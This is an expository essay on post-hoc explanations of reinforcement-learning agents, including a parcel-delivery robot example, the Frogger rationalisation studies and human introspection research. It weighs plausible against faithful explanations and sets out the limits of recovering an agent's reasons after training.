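# Post-hoc explanations of agent behaviour and whether they give the agent's real reasons

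## What would it mean for an explanation to give an agent's real reasons?

A post-hoc explanation is an account, made after an agent has been trained, of why the agent acted as it did. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model that operates software. Usually nobody wrote the rule it follows. Training adjusted the numbers inside a neural network until the behaviour earned enough reward, and the finished network contains no list of reasons that a person could look up. Engineers therefore add an explainer, a second system that produces a sentence, a highlighted picture or a simplified set of rules. This output can satisfy its readers and still be wrong about what produced the action.

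### How an agent trained by reward picks an action

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The goal of training is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole run, even if that means less reward at the next step.

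Reward that comes later usually counts for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, as Murphy works out in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 at the end of 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, and at the end of 17 steps it is worth 0.84. The action value, or Q-value, of an action is the total discounted reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards:

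Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and E is an average over random outcomes. An agent with good estimates of these values only needs to take the action with the highest Q. Q-learning builds the estimates by repeated correction. After each step, it adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action in the new state, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum.

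For example, a walking robot might deliver parcels in an office building. At one junction it can go straight on, by a staircase, and reach the desk in 15 steps, or turn left along a carpeted corridor and reach it in 17. The reward for a delivery is 1, which after discounting is worth 0.86 by the stairs and 0.84 by the corridor, so on distance alone the robot should go straight. But its designers also gave it a penalty of 0.1 for stepping onto the stairs, which discounting does not reduce because it applies on the first step. Going straight is therefore worth 0.76, and a robot that estimates these values accurately turns left.

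Many agents instead choose actions with a policy network, which turns the state directly into an action or a probability for each action. A second network, the critic, estimates future reward. During training, the critic's estimates help identify actions that did better than expected, and the training procedure makes those actions more likely. After training, the policy network can run without the critic. Murphy lists Q-learning, which learns only action values; REINFORCE, which learns only a policy; and A2C and soft actor-critic, which learn a policy together with value estimates.

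If a robot chooses by consulting action values, the explanation "left scored 0.84 and straight scored 0.76" gives two numbers on which its left turn depended. If the robot has a separate policy network, the same numbers would come from a critic that took no part in the turn, and the robot would still go left if the critic were deleted.

### Three accounts of one left turn

Someone who watches the robot go the long way round, and knows nothing about its training, could explain the turn in at least three ways: the robot avoids stairs, it prefers carpet, or it has simply learned to turn left at this junction. All three explanations predict the same route on the current map, so watching more deliveries there can't distinguish them, but changing the map can. If builders replace the stairs with level floor, a robot that was avoiding stairs will go straight, while the other two explanations predict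 that it will still turn left. Removing the carpet and leaving the stairs in place would separate those two. A robot that prefers carpet would then go straight, assuming it takes the shorter route when there is no carpet, and a robot that has learned to turn left would still do so.

| Account | Map as it is | Stairs replaced by level floor | Carpet taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| It avoids stairs | left | straight | left |
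| It prefers carpet | left | left | straight |
| It has learned to turn left here | left | left | left |

Even this experiment can't distinguish a robot with a fixed habit of turning left from one that avoids stairs and also prefers carpet, if either tendency alone is strong enough to make it turn left. Both robots would turn left on all three maps, and only a map with neither stairs nor carpet would distinguish them. An experiment of this sort can rule out an explanation only if that explanation predicts different behaviour from its rivals on the maps tested.

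In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on real driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer. In one example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the model justifies a lane change by citing the tree and the clear lane beside it. If that justification determines the manoeuvre, the car should carry straight on once the tree is gone. The researchers used image-editing tools to build test scenes with changes of this kind.

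Most people would give the stairs explanation without testing it, because it would be their own reason if they were carrying a parcel. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that everyday users more readily attribute agency to systems that make a series of decisions than to those that make only one, and that explanations may then need to refer to the agent's intent and beliefs. People will therefore readily accept a sentence about what the robot "wanted", whether or not anything in the network corresponds to it.

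### Post-hoc or built-in, plausible or faithful

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers, separates intrinsic from post-hoc explanations. An explanation is intrinsic when the policy itself has a readable form, such as a set of rules. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second system, an explainer, after the policy has been learned, whatever form the policy has. If the robot runs on the rule "when there are stairs ahead and another way round, take the other way", a person who reads the rule is reading the policy. If it runs on a neural network, an engineer can fit a small decision tree to the network's choices and read the tree instead. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in a survey with the same title, note that such a stand-in can match the policy well but is still an approximation of it.

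A built-in explanation is closer to the decision, but calling an explanation built-in doesn't guarantee that it gives the real reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an influential paper on explanations of language-processing models, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, the weights that set how much a network draws on each word. Researchers took these weights to be a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on that. The robot's rule about stairs can also mislead. If the sensor behind the word "stairs" also responds to any dark patch of floor, the rule's wording is misleading even though the rule really is the policy.

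Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately represent how the model reached its decision. An explanation can be either one without the other. Their standard example of an explanation that is only plausible comes from a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then produces similar text for a model's decisions. Nothing in that training ties the text to the model. (When such a generator explains an agent's behaviour by giving the reason a person might have had, the method is called rationalisation.) Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with such an explanation, and believes that it shows how the program made the prediction.

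It follows, in their view, that human opinion has no place in a test of faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model, since if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They judge its plausibility instead. Improvement in people's work is not evidence of faithfulness either. In their thought experiment, an explainer highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible and distrust it when they looked odd. They would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

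### Predicting the agent and describing its computation

"Accurately represents the process" can still mean more than one thing. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it correctly predicts what the agent does, including when the situation changes. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test language models against a standard of this kind. An observer, itself a language model, sees a question and the model's answer, and must predict the model's answer to a slightly different question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. In one of their examples, the model gives different diagnoses for two patients who differ only in age, so a faithful explanation should have mentioned age. Similarly, the robot's explanation would be behaviourally faithful if someone who had heard "it avoids stairs" could predict its route on the altered maps.

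Some claims of this sort can be checked without an observer. For example, "On the map without stairs, the robot goes straight" is true exactly when the policy, run on that map, outputs "straight". *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) bases its definition of a directly verifiable claim on this, and does not require the explanation to describe the whole mechanism.

Mechanistic faithfulness is more demanding because it requires the steps in the explanation to be the steps of the agent's own computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this explanatory faithfulness. Under their definition, when the explanation is run as an algorithm, its intermediate results should closely match the network's internal activations, layer by layer, over the range of inputs in question. Equal outputs are not enough if different algorithms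 produced them. The terms vary between authors. Foutter and colleagues also use "mechanistic" for a causal role inside the computation, but they test for it by intervention. If "keep lane" is overwritten with "turn right" in the car's written reasoning, the car must turn right. By "behavioural", however, they mean only that the written reasoning is consistent with the scene and the action. They show that a mechanistically faithful model must pass this consistency check, but that passing it is weak evidence of mechanistic faithfulness, since a model can write a consistent justification and compute its path another way.

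An account can be behaviourally faithful without being mechanistically faithful, as two versions of the delivery robot show. The first estimates action values, 0.84 for left and 0.76 for straight, and takes the action with the larger value. The second has only a policy network, trained to copy the first robot's choices. If the copy is perfect, both robots make the same turn on every map, and the explanation "it works out the value of each route, with a deduction for stairs, and takes the better one" predicts both without error. It also describes how the first robot chooses, but the second may not compute or compare route values at all.

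Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They left the merits of this assumption for later discussion. If it held, the difference between the two standards would disappear, but it is hard to see how it could hold in general. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a network may predict a natural phenomenon perfectly without working as the phenomenon works, and that greater accuracy does not make the two work alike. The same reasoning applies to an explainer that predicts an agent. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add that explanations drawn from behaviour alone may be identical for components that are built differently. They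 also find that an account that correctly reconstructs every component, and how the components fit together, recovers the behaviour of the whole.

When an agent explains its own action, the computation that writes the explanation may not draw on the action's cause, even if the explanation happens to name it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes this point about language models, which could pass every behavioural test without drawing on the causes of their actions when explaining them, or draw on those causes and still fail the tests.

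The mechanism matters because nobody can test the two robots in every state. A robot that detects stairs and a robot that detects any drop in the floor may agree on every map of this building and still behave differently at the first ramp. Their internal computation, rather than their past agreement, determines what each will do there. If they did agree in every possible state, a person who only had to share a corridor with them would lose nothing by ignoring the mechanism. Mechanistic faithfulness is also hard to establish, and it doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, since a complete list of the network's multiplications would meet the standard but help no one.

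Whichever standard applies, faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than with a simple yes or no. An explanation is simpler than the network it explains, so it loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the two will not match on some inputs. A critic can therefore always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg call instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness, which may vary across tasks and regions of inputs. For example, "It avoids stairs" might be a reliable guide to the robot's behaviour on the ground floor but a poor one near the lifts.

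### Who needs which standard

The office worker who wants to know whether the parcel will still arrive while the stairs are closed needs behavioural faithfulness, and only for situations that are likely to come up. An engineer who has to change the robot also needs to know what causes its behaviour. If it turns left because of the carpet, increasing the penalty for stairs may not address the cause, and an explanation that only predicts the turn could lead her to change the wrong part of the system. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe the same danger for developers who try to correct a model's reliance on an irrelevant feature.

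The evidence an auditor needs depends on the rule she enforces. If the rule is that the outcome must not change when a certain fact about a person changes, experiments on behaviour can provide much of that evidence. If the rule forbids any use of that fact, or covers situations that nobody has tried, she has reason to examine the agent's internal workings. The law does not always settle which kind of rule applies. For example, American lenders must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, and those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the decision. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this requirement of accuracy is genuine but incompletely specified, because it leaves open which comparisons count and how to combine them. Different reasonable choices can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

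## How does a rationalising explainer work, and what was claimed for it?

Jacovi and Goldberg's example of an explanation that is only plausible was the output of a text generator that imitates the explanations people write. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues had already built such a system for an agent, described in *Rationalization* (2017). The agent played *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river, jumping between logs. As the frog moves, the program produces first-person sentences like those a player might say. The researchers defined AI rationalisation as explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior", and they stated that the explanation need not represent how the agent decided.

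### From twelve players' remarks to a sentence for every move

Twelve players on three continents recorded themselves playing and talking through their choices. They had the recordings transcribed by an online service and matched their own remarks to particular moves, which produced 225 pairs of remarks and moves. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules for the kinds of sentence that suit each kind of event in the game. They needed the grammar to have a right answer to score against, because a player speaking freely might make any of several apt remarks about the same jump.

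Each rule applies to a triple (s₁, a, s₂), where s₁ is the state before the move, a is the move, and s₂ is the state after it. A state consists of the frog's coordinates and the layout of cars and logs. The researchers used the grammar to write a sentence for every possible triple on a map. They set aside a fifth of the triples under each rule for testing and trained a neural network on the rest. They blanked out 30% of the rows in each training map so that the network would not memorise the maps.

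The network was an encoder-decoder, a design used mainly for machine translation and dialogue. The encoder turns an input sequence into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers into words, one after another. The input here was the triple, written out as a string of symbols, instead of a sentence to translate.

The researchers scored each of the network's sentences by finding the grammar sentence closest to it in wording and checking whether that sentence belonged to the same rule as the test sentence. They discarded outputs that did not closely resemble any grammar sentence. They tested the network on three maps with different densities of cars and logs, and compared it with a baseline that always used the map's most common rule.

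| Share of the map filled with cars and logs | Network | Most common rule every time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.777 | 0.168 |
| 50% | 0.687 | 0.204 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.178 |

A second baseline, which picked grammar sentences at random, scored zero on all three maps, so the network had clearly learned which kind of remark fits which situation. But an accuracy of 0.80 means only that the network usually produced the kind of sentence the grammar prescribes, and the grammar generalises what twelve people said about their own play. The score doesn't depend on the agent at all. Because the grammar could supply a sentence for any triple, the researchers could have trained and tested this explainer before any agent had learned to play.

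### One sentence for two different frogs

Ehsan and colleagues describe their method as translating an agent's internal representations into natural language. "Internal" is a generous word for what the network received, which was the position of the frog, the layout of the board and the direction of the move. The input did not include the agent's action values, its reward, or anything from inside a policy network. If e is the sentence and g is the trained explainer, then

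e = g(s₁, a, s₂)

and the agent can affect e only through the move it makes and the result of that move, both of which are visible to anyone watching the screen.

Suppose two frogs stand on the same square with a truck approaching from the left. Frog A has learned accurate action values, with moving right worth 0.7 and staying put worth 0.1 because the truck would hit it. Frog B has learned to move right from this square whether or not there is traffic. Both move right, and both boards change in the same way, so the explainer receives the same triple twice. If it produces "I moved right to get away from the truck" for Frog A, it produces the same sentence for Frog B, even though it is true only of A. The sentence would also stay the same if an engineer replaced all of A's action values with different ones that still favoured moving right.

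The explainer may still be right much of the time. Most agents that play Frogger well probably respond to traffic, so a remark about traffic will often mention something that mattered. But the explainer is then right because the agent resembles the people who supplied the remarks, and it cannot detect when an agent does not. The researchers gave a reason to doubt this resemblance. They considered Frogger a notable test because reinforcement learning does not learn to play the game as people do.

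The explainer also uses s₂, the board after the move, which the frog had not seen when it chose. A sentence can therefore present the result of a move as the motive for it. The grammar has a sentence for every possible triple, so bad moves get one as well as good moves. A sensible reason for a move is thus no evidence that the agent had one. A large language model could write more fluent sentences from the same inputs, but they would have the same limitation.

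### How listeners rated the explanations

Ehsan and his co-authors expected people to find rationalisations more satisfying than other explanations. To test this, they asked 53 adults to imagine living inside a protective dome and relying on robots to fetch their food. The participants watched six videos from a redrawn version of Frogger, in which three robots performed the same task identically and differed only in their commentary. Robot A gave rationalisations, Robot B announced each move with a sentence such as "I will move right", and Robot C displayed utility values without any words. Three videos showed success and three showed failure.

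Robot A received the most first places, Robot B the most second places and Robot C the most third places. The differences between all pairs of robots were statistically significant, including the closest pair, A and B (p = 0.0059). One participant felt that Robot A was more like a friend than a robot. Another felt able to "get into" its mind, while a few complained that it talked too much.

If the robots chose their moves by comparing utilities, then only Robot C, which came last, showed the quantities on which the choice depended. But it showed them as bare numbers, which are hard to read, and none of the robots put the real reasons into words. The participants preferred a reason in plain English to a set of figures or to no reason at all. This doesn't show that people prefer invented reasons to real ones, since they might have liked a true reason in plain English just as much.

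The group trained its next explainer directly on players' words, without a grammar. For *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected more than 2,000 spoken explanations from 60 players, pausing the game for ten seconds after every move so that the player could talk. They built a focused-view version, which received only a window of 7 × 7 squares around the frog, and a complete-view version, which received the whole board. The group had found that a Q-learning agent could play the game well with a limited window, so the complete-view version's explanations could mention trucks and logs that such an agent had never observed.

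For one move to the right, the focused-view version generated an explanation about avoiding cars to the left and in front, while the complete-view version generated one about being nearer the centre, which would leave more time to react to cars from either side. These reasons have different implications for what the frog would do if the cars in front disappeared. Neither version had information about the decision that could show which reason was correct.

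In the first of two studies, 128 people watched five moves, each with three explanations: one from the network, one drawn at random from the players' remarks, and one that three researchers had unanimously picked as the best human remark. Half of the participants saw the focused-view version and half the complete-view version. They rated each explanation on whether it gave them confidence in the character, sounded human, justified the action and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. Both versions were rated higher than the random remarks on all four questions, but lower than the best human remarks. The researchers acknowledged that random remarks are a low baseline, though enough to show that the output was not nonsense.

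The moves in these videos came from human players, so the participants were not rating explanations of a trained agent's decisions. They also could not have checked an explanation against the reason for the move, because nobody had shown them that reason. One participant's comment suggests that some people instead asked whether these were "the same reasons I would [give] for this action". That is a judgement of plausibility, even when it is listed under understanding.

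In the second study, 65 other people compared the two versions directly. More of them chose the complete-view version for confidence in the agent (48 to 15), as a way for a robot to explain a mistake (46 to 17), and as a way to explain an unexpected action (45 to 18). Participants described the agent with complete-view explanations as a long-term planner and the one with focused-view explanations as short-sighted, although the moves were the same and only the wording of the explanations differed.

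Some participants also wanted to act on the explanations. One expected the longer ones to reveal the steps behind a robot's mistake, so that people could "fix a problem within that reasoning". But the reasoning would have come from the remarks of 60 players, so an engineer who tried to correct it might change nothing that had contributed to the mistake.

### The argument for explaining as people do

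In 2017 Ehsan and colleagues argued for rationalisation while conceding that it sacrifices absolute accuracy for speed, and that users who need something deeper may need other tools as well. They had in mind a person without technical training who works beside a robot, for example on a search-and-rescue mission. She may have only seconds to decide whether to follow it. "The action had the highest Q value given this state" could be a true explanation of what a Q-learning robot did, but it would be useless to her. "The path ahead is blocked" gives her something she can check. The method also works with any agent whose states and actions can be written as strings, so engineers do not have to rebuild the agent to use it.

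Beyond speed and accessibility, the researchers hoped that humanlike explanations would improve satisfaction, confidence, rapport and people's willingness to use autonomous systems. These are real benefits if the robot is reliable, because a rescuer who distrusts it may waste time or ignore a warning. If the robot is unreliable, the same explanation would give her unwarranted confidence. Ehsan and colleagues proposed a later experiment that would add more and more error to the rationalisations, to find out how inaccurate they could be before confidence and rapport suffered. If people's confidence survived a lot of error, that would be a reason to worry about the method.

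The group's claims for the sentences also changed. In 2017 the researchers required a rationalisation to give some insight into *what* the agent is doing, which a description of the board and the move can provide. Two years later they called the output a "rationale" instead, partly because "rationalisation" can suggest making excuses. Ehsan and colleagues wrote that rationales do not necessarily reveal the true decision process but still provide insights about *why* an agent made a decision. This claim is stronger than the 2017 one, and neither the design nor the ratings support it.

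The researchers also pointed out that humans do not always have conscious access to their reasons and, when pressed, may make up a plausible explanation on the spot. Listeners still accept such explanations as giving some insight into the speaker's mind. If people accept this from each other, a machine that does the same would seem to meet the ordinary standard.

### How well people report their own reasons

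Psychologists have good evidence that people sometimes give reasons that played no part in what they did. In the best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

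A less famous experiment in the same paper is more relevant to explainers. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, asked women to read a job application and judge the applicant's intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee during the interview, and measured how much each one changed the judgements. The readers' own reports of these effects were very accurate for intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94, but not for likeability (−0.31), sympathy (0.14) or flexibility (0.11). Another group, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect their judgements. Their guesses closely matched the readers' reports, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99, and were about as accurate as those reports.

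Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups drew on the same common beliefs about what influences what. Readers were right when those beliefs happened to fit the case. The authors therefore proposed that a correct report should count as awareness of one's own mental processes only if it is more accurate than an outside observer's guess. The Frogger explainer cannot pass that test, because it has the same information about the decision as an observer. It applies common beliefs, expressed in other people's remarks, about why someone would jump to the right.

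The stockings result can be interpreted in other ways. Nisbett and Wilson had looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they conceded that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Stafford (2020) argues in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* that it may be rational to give and defend a poor answer when a psychologist asks which of several identical objects is best. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the same experiment, argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection was supposed to reveal.

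*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports results that are harder to explain away. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13% of 354 trials, and in no more than 26% by any measure. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real ones. Some participants cited a feature that only the rejected face had, so it could not have been the reason for their choice.

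Others cited a feature of the face they had originally picked, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn photograph, so their real preference had left some trace in what they said. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) ran a new experiment with 80 people, reported in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. They compared the wording of 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones and found very few differences. A listener could not reliably tell from the words alone whether someone was describing a choice they had made. This supports part of the comparison with machines, because it shows that sincere human explanations can be fluent, detailed and wrong, and that fluency is a poor guide to which ones are wrong.

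### Where the comparison with people fails

But people's reports are not always this bad. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked participants to make 100 choices between two homes, or between two films, that varied in nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the weights independently by fitting mathematical models to the choices. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films.

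Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They showed each participant's choices to an observer, whom they paid for accuracy. The participants' own reports still accounted for two to five times as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' reports did. Participants knew that they should attend to how they were choosing, and accuracy varied greatly between individuals, so the result may not extend to hurried decisions in daily life. But it shows that some people sometimes have information about their own choices that nobody could get from watching them.

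The analogy with the Frogger explainer breaks down here. A person who says why she turned left may be wrong, but the same brain made the turn and produces the report, and information can pass from one process to the other. Nisbett and Wilson, for all their scepticism, accepted that people have private knowledge of what they were attending to and what they intended. When we accept someone's account of her reasons, we are partly relying on that knowledge. The Frogger explainer has no equivalent, because no information about the agent's estimates or goals reaches it. (A language model that explains its own action is a different case, since the same network produces both.)

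Human rationalisations can also affect what the person does next, and Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that this is why people rationalise at all. Much human behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social convention, which are shaped by evolution, reward and culture and are often sensible even though they involve no reasoning. In his example, a baby crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct. If the baby then comes to believe that heights are dangerous, it has invented a reason that did not cause the movement but is true and useful. Cushman calls this a useful fiction, because it lets the baby reason with something that was previously only an instinct.

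The benefit depends on the person adopting the invented belief or desire. Cushman cites experiments in which people who choose one of two similar objects come to value it more and are more likely to choose it again. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, likewise found that people who mistakenly rejected an outcome they had wanted changed their later preferences. An explanation that was false of the first decision may therefore become a fair guide to later ones. The Frogger system, by contrast, never feeds its explanations back to the agent, so saying that the frog was avoiding trucks does not make it more likely to avoid the next one.

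How often people benefit in this way is disputed. Stafford calculates that several of the experiments behind Cushman's argument shifted ratings modestly, by about 1% to 13% of the scale. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), another reply to Cushman, argues that he goes too far in treating rationalisation as mostly right on average, and that rationalisation is unlikely to be adaptive in many important settings.

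One version of Cushman's argument could still apply to machines. He suggests that observers, too, can learn from a false account of someone else's behaviour. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. A mother who sees others avoiding it might assume that they believe it is dangerous. They may only be following the custom, but most of the forbidden species are toxic, so she learns something true. Similarly, a new Frogger player who is told that the frog stepped back to avoid falling off a log could learn something true about logs, even if the frog was following a fixed habit.

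The fact she learned would be about the game, though, and it would be true only because training had made the frog's behaviour sensible. Cushman himself notes that rationalising an action that was simply an error would spread the error into a person's beliefs. People often ask for an explanation because an agent has made a mistake or done something strange. If the frog jumps into the river because of a fault in its training, and the explainer gives a good human reason for jumping, the listener may form a false belief about the river as well as about the frog.

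## Can an agent's reasons be recovered once training is over?

The Frogger explainer received no information about the agent's estimates. If an agent chooses by action values, an engineer could give those values to the explainer. But an action value is a total, and many different expectations about the future add up to the same total.

The delivery robot valued going straight on at 0.76, after the deduction for the stairs. Robots with quite different expectations could arrive at the same number:

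| What the robot expects if it goes straight on | Calculation | Action value |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery in 15 steps, with a penalty for the stairs | 0.86 − 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Delivery in 27 steps because of a crowd on the stairs, with no penalty | 0.99²⁷ | 0.76 |
| Delivery in 15 steps with no penalty, but a 12% chance that a locked door prevents it | 0.88 × 0.86 | 0.76 |

An explainer that receives only the scores, 0.76 for straight and 0.84 for left, can show that left scored higher, but not whether the penalty, the crowd or the door lowered the score for straight. An engineer would respond differently to each of these causes.

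### A proof about a single value

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) seek to explain an agent's actions by the outcome it is trying to bring about. They ask which future states the agent counts on when it prefers one action to another, and set aside how the network computes its values. Their Theorem 1 states that if a task has more than one optimal policy, nobody can produce such an explanation after training, because the values are ambiguous.

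Their counterexample is a two-step task without discounting. The agent first goes up or down, for no reward. Going in the same direction again then earns 2, and switching direction earns 1. The start is therefore worth 2, and the agent can earn that 2 by going up twice or down twice. Someone who knows only the start value can't tell which route the agent expects to follow.

They conclude that, in practice, nobody can reliably explain an agent by training a model on the behaviour of earlier agents with similar values. Ties between actions also occur outside invented examples. Yau and colleagues trained an agent to drive a taxi around a grid, and at one point its two best actions led along different but equally good routes.

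In their conclusion, Yau and colleagues write that they have proved that no post-hoc method could generate explanations of this kind. The counterexample does not support so broad a claim, because the argument concerns "a single value estimate" and a Q-learning agent stores a value for every action in every state, which makes six values in the two-step task. If the agent has just gone up, an analyst who has all six values and knows where each action leads can see that going up again is worth 2 and going down only 1, so she can predict the rest of the route. People usually ask for an explanation of an action the agent has already taken, and in this example nothing remains ambiguous once the first action is known. Before the first action there is a tie, but the agent breaks ties arbitrarily and may not have an intended route to discover.

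The theorem is also narrower than it needs to be. It applies only to tasks with several optimal policies, but the three robots in the table share the value 0.76 even though no routes are tied.

### What the full set of values reveals

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much a full set of action values reveals about the reward. An analyst also needs to know how likely each action is to lead to each next state. She can then recover the reward for any action by subtraction:

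r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state)

For example, after one step onto the stairs the robot has 14 steps left, so the next state is worth 0.99¹⁴, or 0.87. Subtracting 0.99 × 0.87 from 0.76 leaves −0.10, which is the stairs penalty. For the robot that expected a crowd, the next state is 26 steps from the desk and worth 0.77, so the same subtraction leaves zero. We can therefore tell the two robots apart from the full table, but not from the single number.

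If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the subtraction recovers it exactly. If the reward can also depend on what happens next, the analyst recovers only its average. Suppose the robot slips on one in ten of its steps onto the stairs, without losing any time. A penalty of 0.1 for every such step and a penalty of 1 for every slip would produce identical tables. But if the building's owner fitted non-slip strips and retrained the robot, it would still favour the corridor under the first penalty and would favour the stairs under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for rewards of this kind, values from one environment may place no constraint on the reward for actions that have different consequences in another.

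An analyst who knows only each action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average, can recover less about the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that advantages also fail to rule out extra rewards that cancel out over time, such as a bonus for entering a corridor and an equivalent penalty for leaving it. All of these results assume accurate values. If the robot's table contains mistakes, the subtraction returns a mixture of reward and error.

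### Running the agent forward

An analyst with a simulator can use forward simulation, which doesn't require reconstructing the reward. She puts the trained agent into a copy of its environment, lets it choose its preferred action at each step, and records where it goes. If the environment is random, she repeats the run many times and counts the outcomes. To examine an alternative, she forces a different first action and then lets the agent continue. The method is entirely post-hoc and works for any agent she can run.

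But forward simulation shows what will happen, which is not always what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues list several reasons for a difference, including changes between training and use, biases in the learning method, and the way many agents learn from a stored sample of past experience. Suppose the robot learned its values while a daily crowd made the stairs route take 27 steps. The crowd has gone, but the robot still turns left because its values have not changed. A simulation of the stairs route now ends in a delivery after 15 steps, worth 0.86, which is better than the corridor. The left turn looks like a mistake, and nothing in the simulation shows that the crowd caused it. The analyst might notice that the simulated return is 0.10 higher than the stored value, but a locked door during training could have produced the same gap.

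How much this matters depends on how often agents' expectations are wrong. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of Yau and colleagues' paper criticised it for not stating clearly that it assumed a mismatch between the agent's model and the true environment, and suggested experiments to show that such mismatches occur in the real world. The paper does include a poorly trained blackjack agent that stopped drawing cards early because it overestimated the risk of going bust. Forward simulation gives the right answer when the agent has learned accurately and the environment has not changed, but an engineer investigating a failure has less reason to assume either condition.

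An analyst can learn more from an agent that accepts many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offered such an agent choices between two goals that it could not both achieve. A competent agent's choice indicates which goal is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices reveal the probability P that an action leads to a particular state. The researchers proved a limit on the error of the resulting estimate P̂:

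|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. For an agent that is optimal with up to 51 sub-goals, the method estimates a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error was low even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

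So an analyst can sometimes recover a model of the environment from behaviour alone, after training. This model describes how the environment really works. The agent's own picture of the environment may be mistaken, and she can treat the model as that picture only if she assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to it. Richens and colleagues add that having such a model doesn't prove that the agent uses it to plan. They also proved that the method can recover nothing from an agent that is competent only at immediate goals. An analyst couldn't use the method on the delivery robot either, because the robot has only one goal.

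### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Analysts often have no action values to examine, because the agent runs on a policy network or because its owner keeps the details private. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. However, many different rewards make the same policy optimal, a central difficulty that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

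The corridor route is worth 0.843, and the stairs route is worth 0.860 without a penalty. Any stairs penalty above 0.017 therefore makes the left turn optimal, and so does any bonus above 0.017 for stepping onto the carpet. Nobody watching the robot on this map could distinguish a penalty of 0.02 from a penalty of 50. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. That rule selects a reward, but designers have no particular reason to choose rewards with wide margins.

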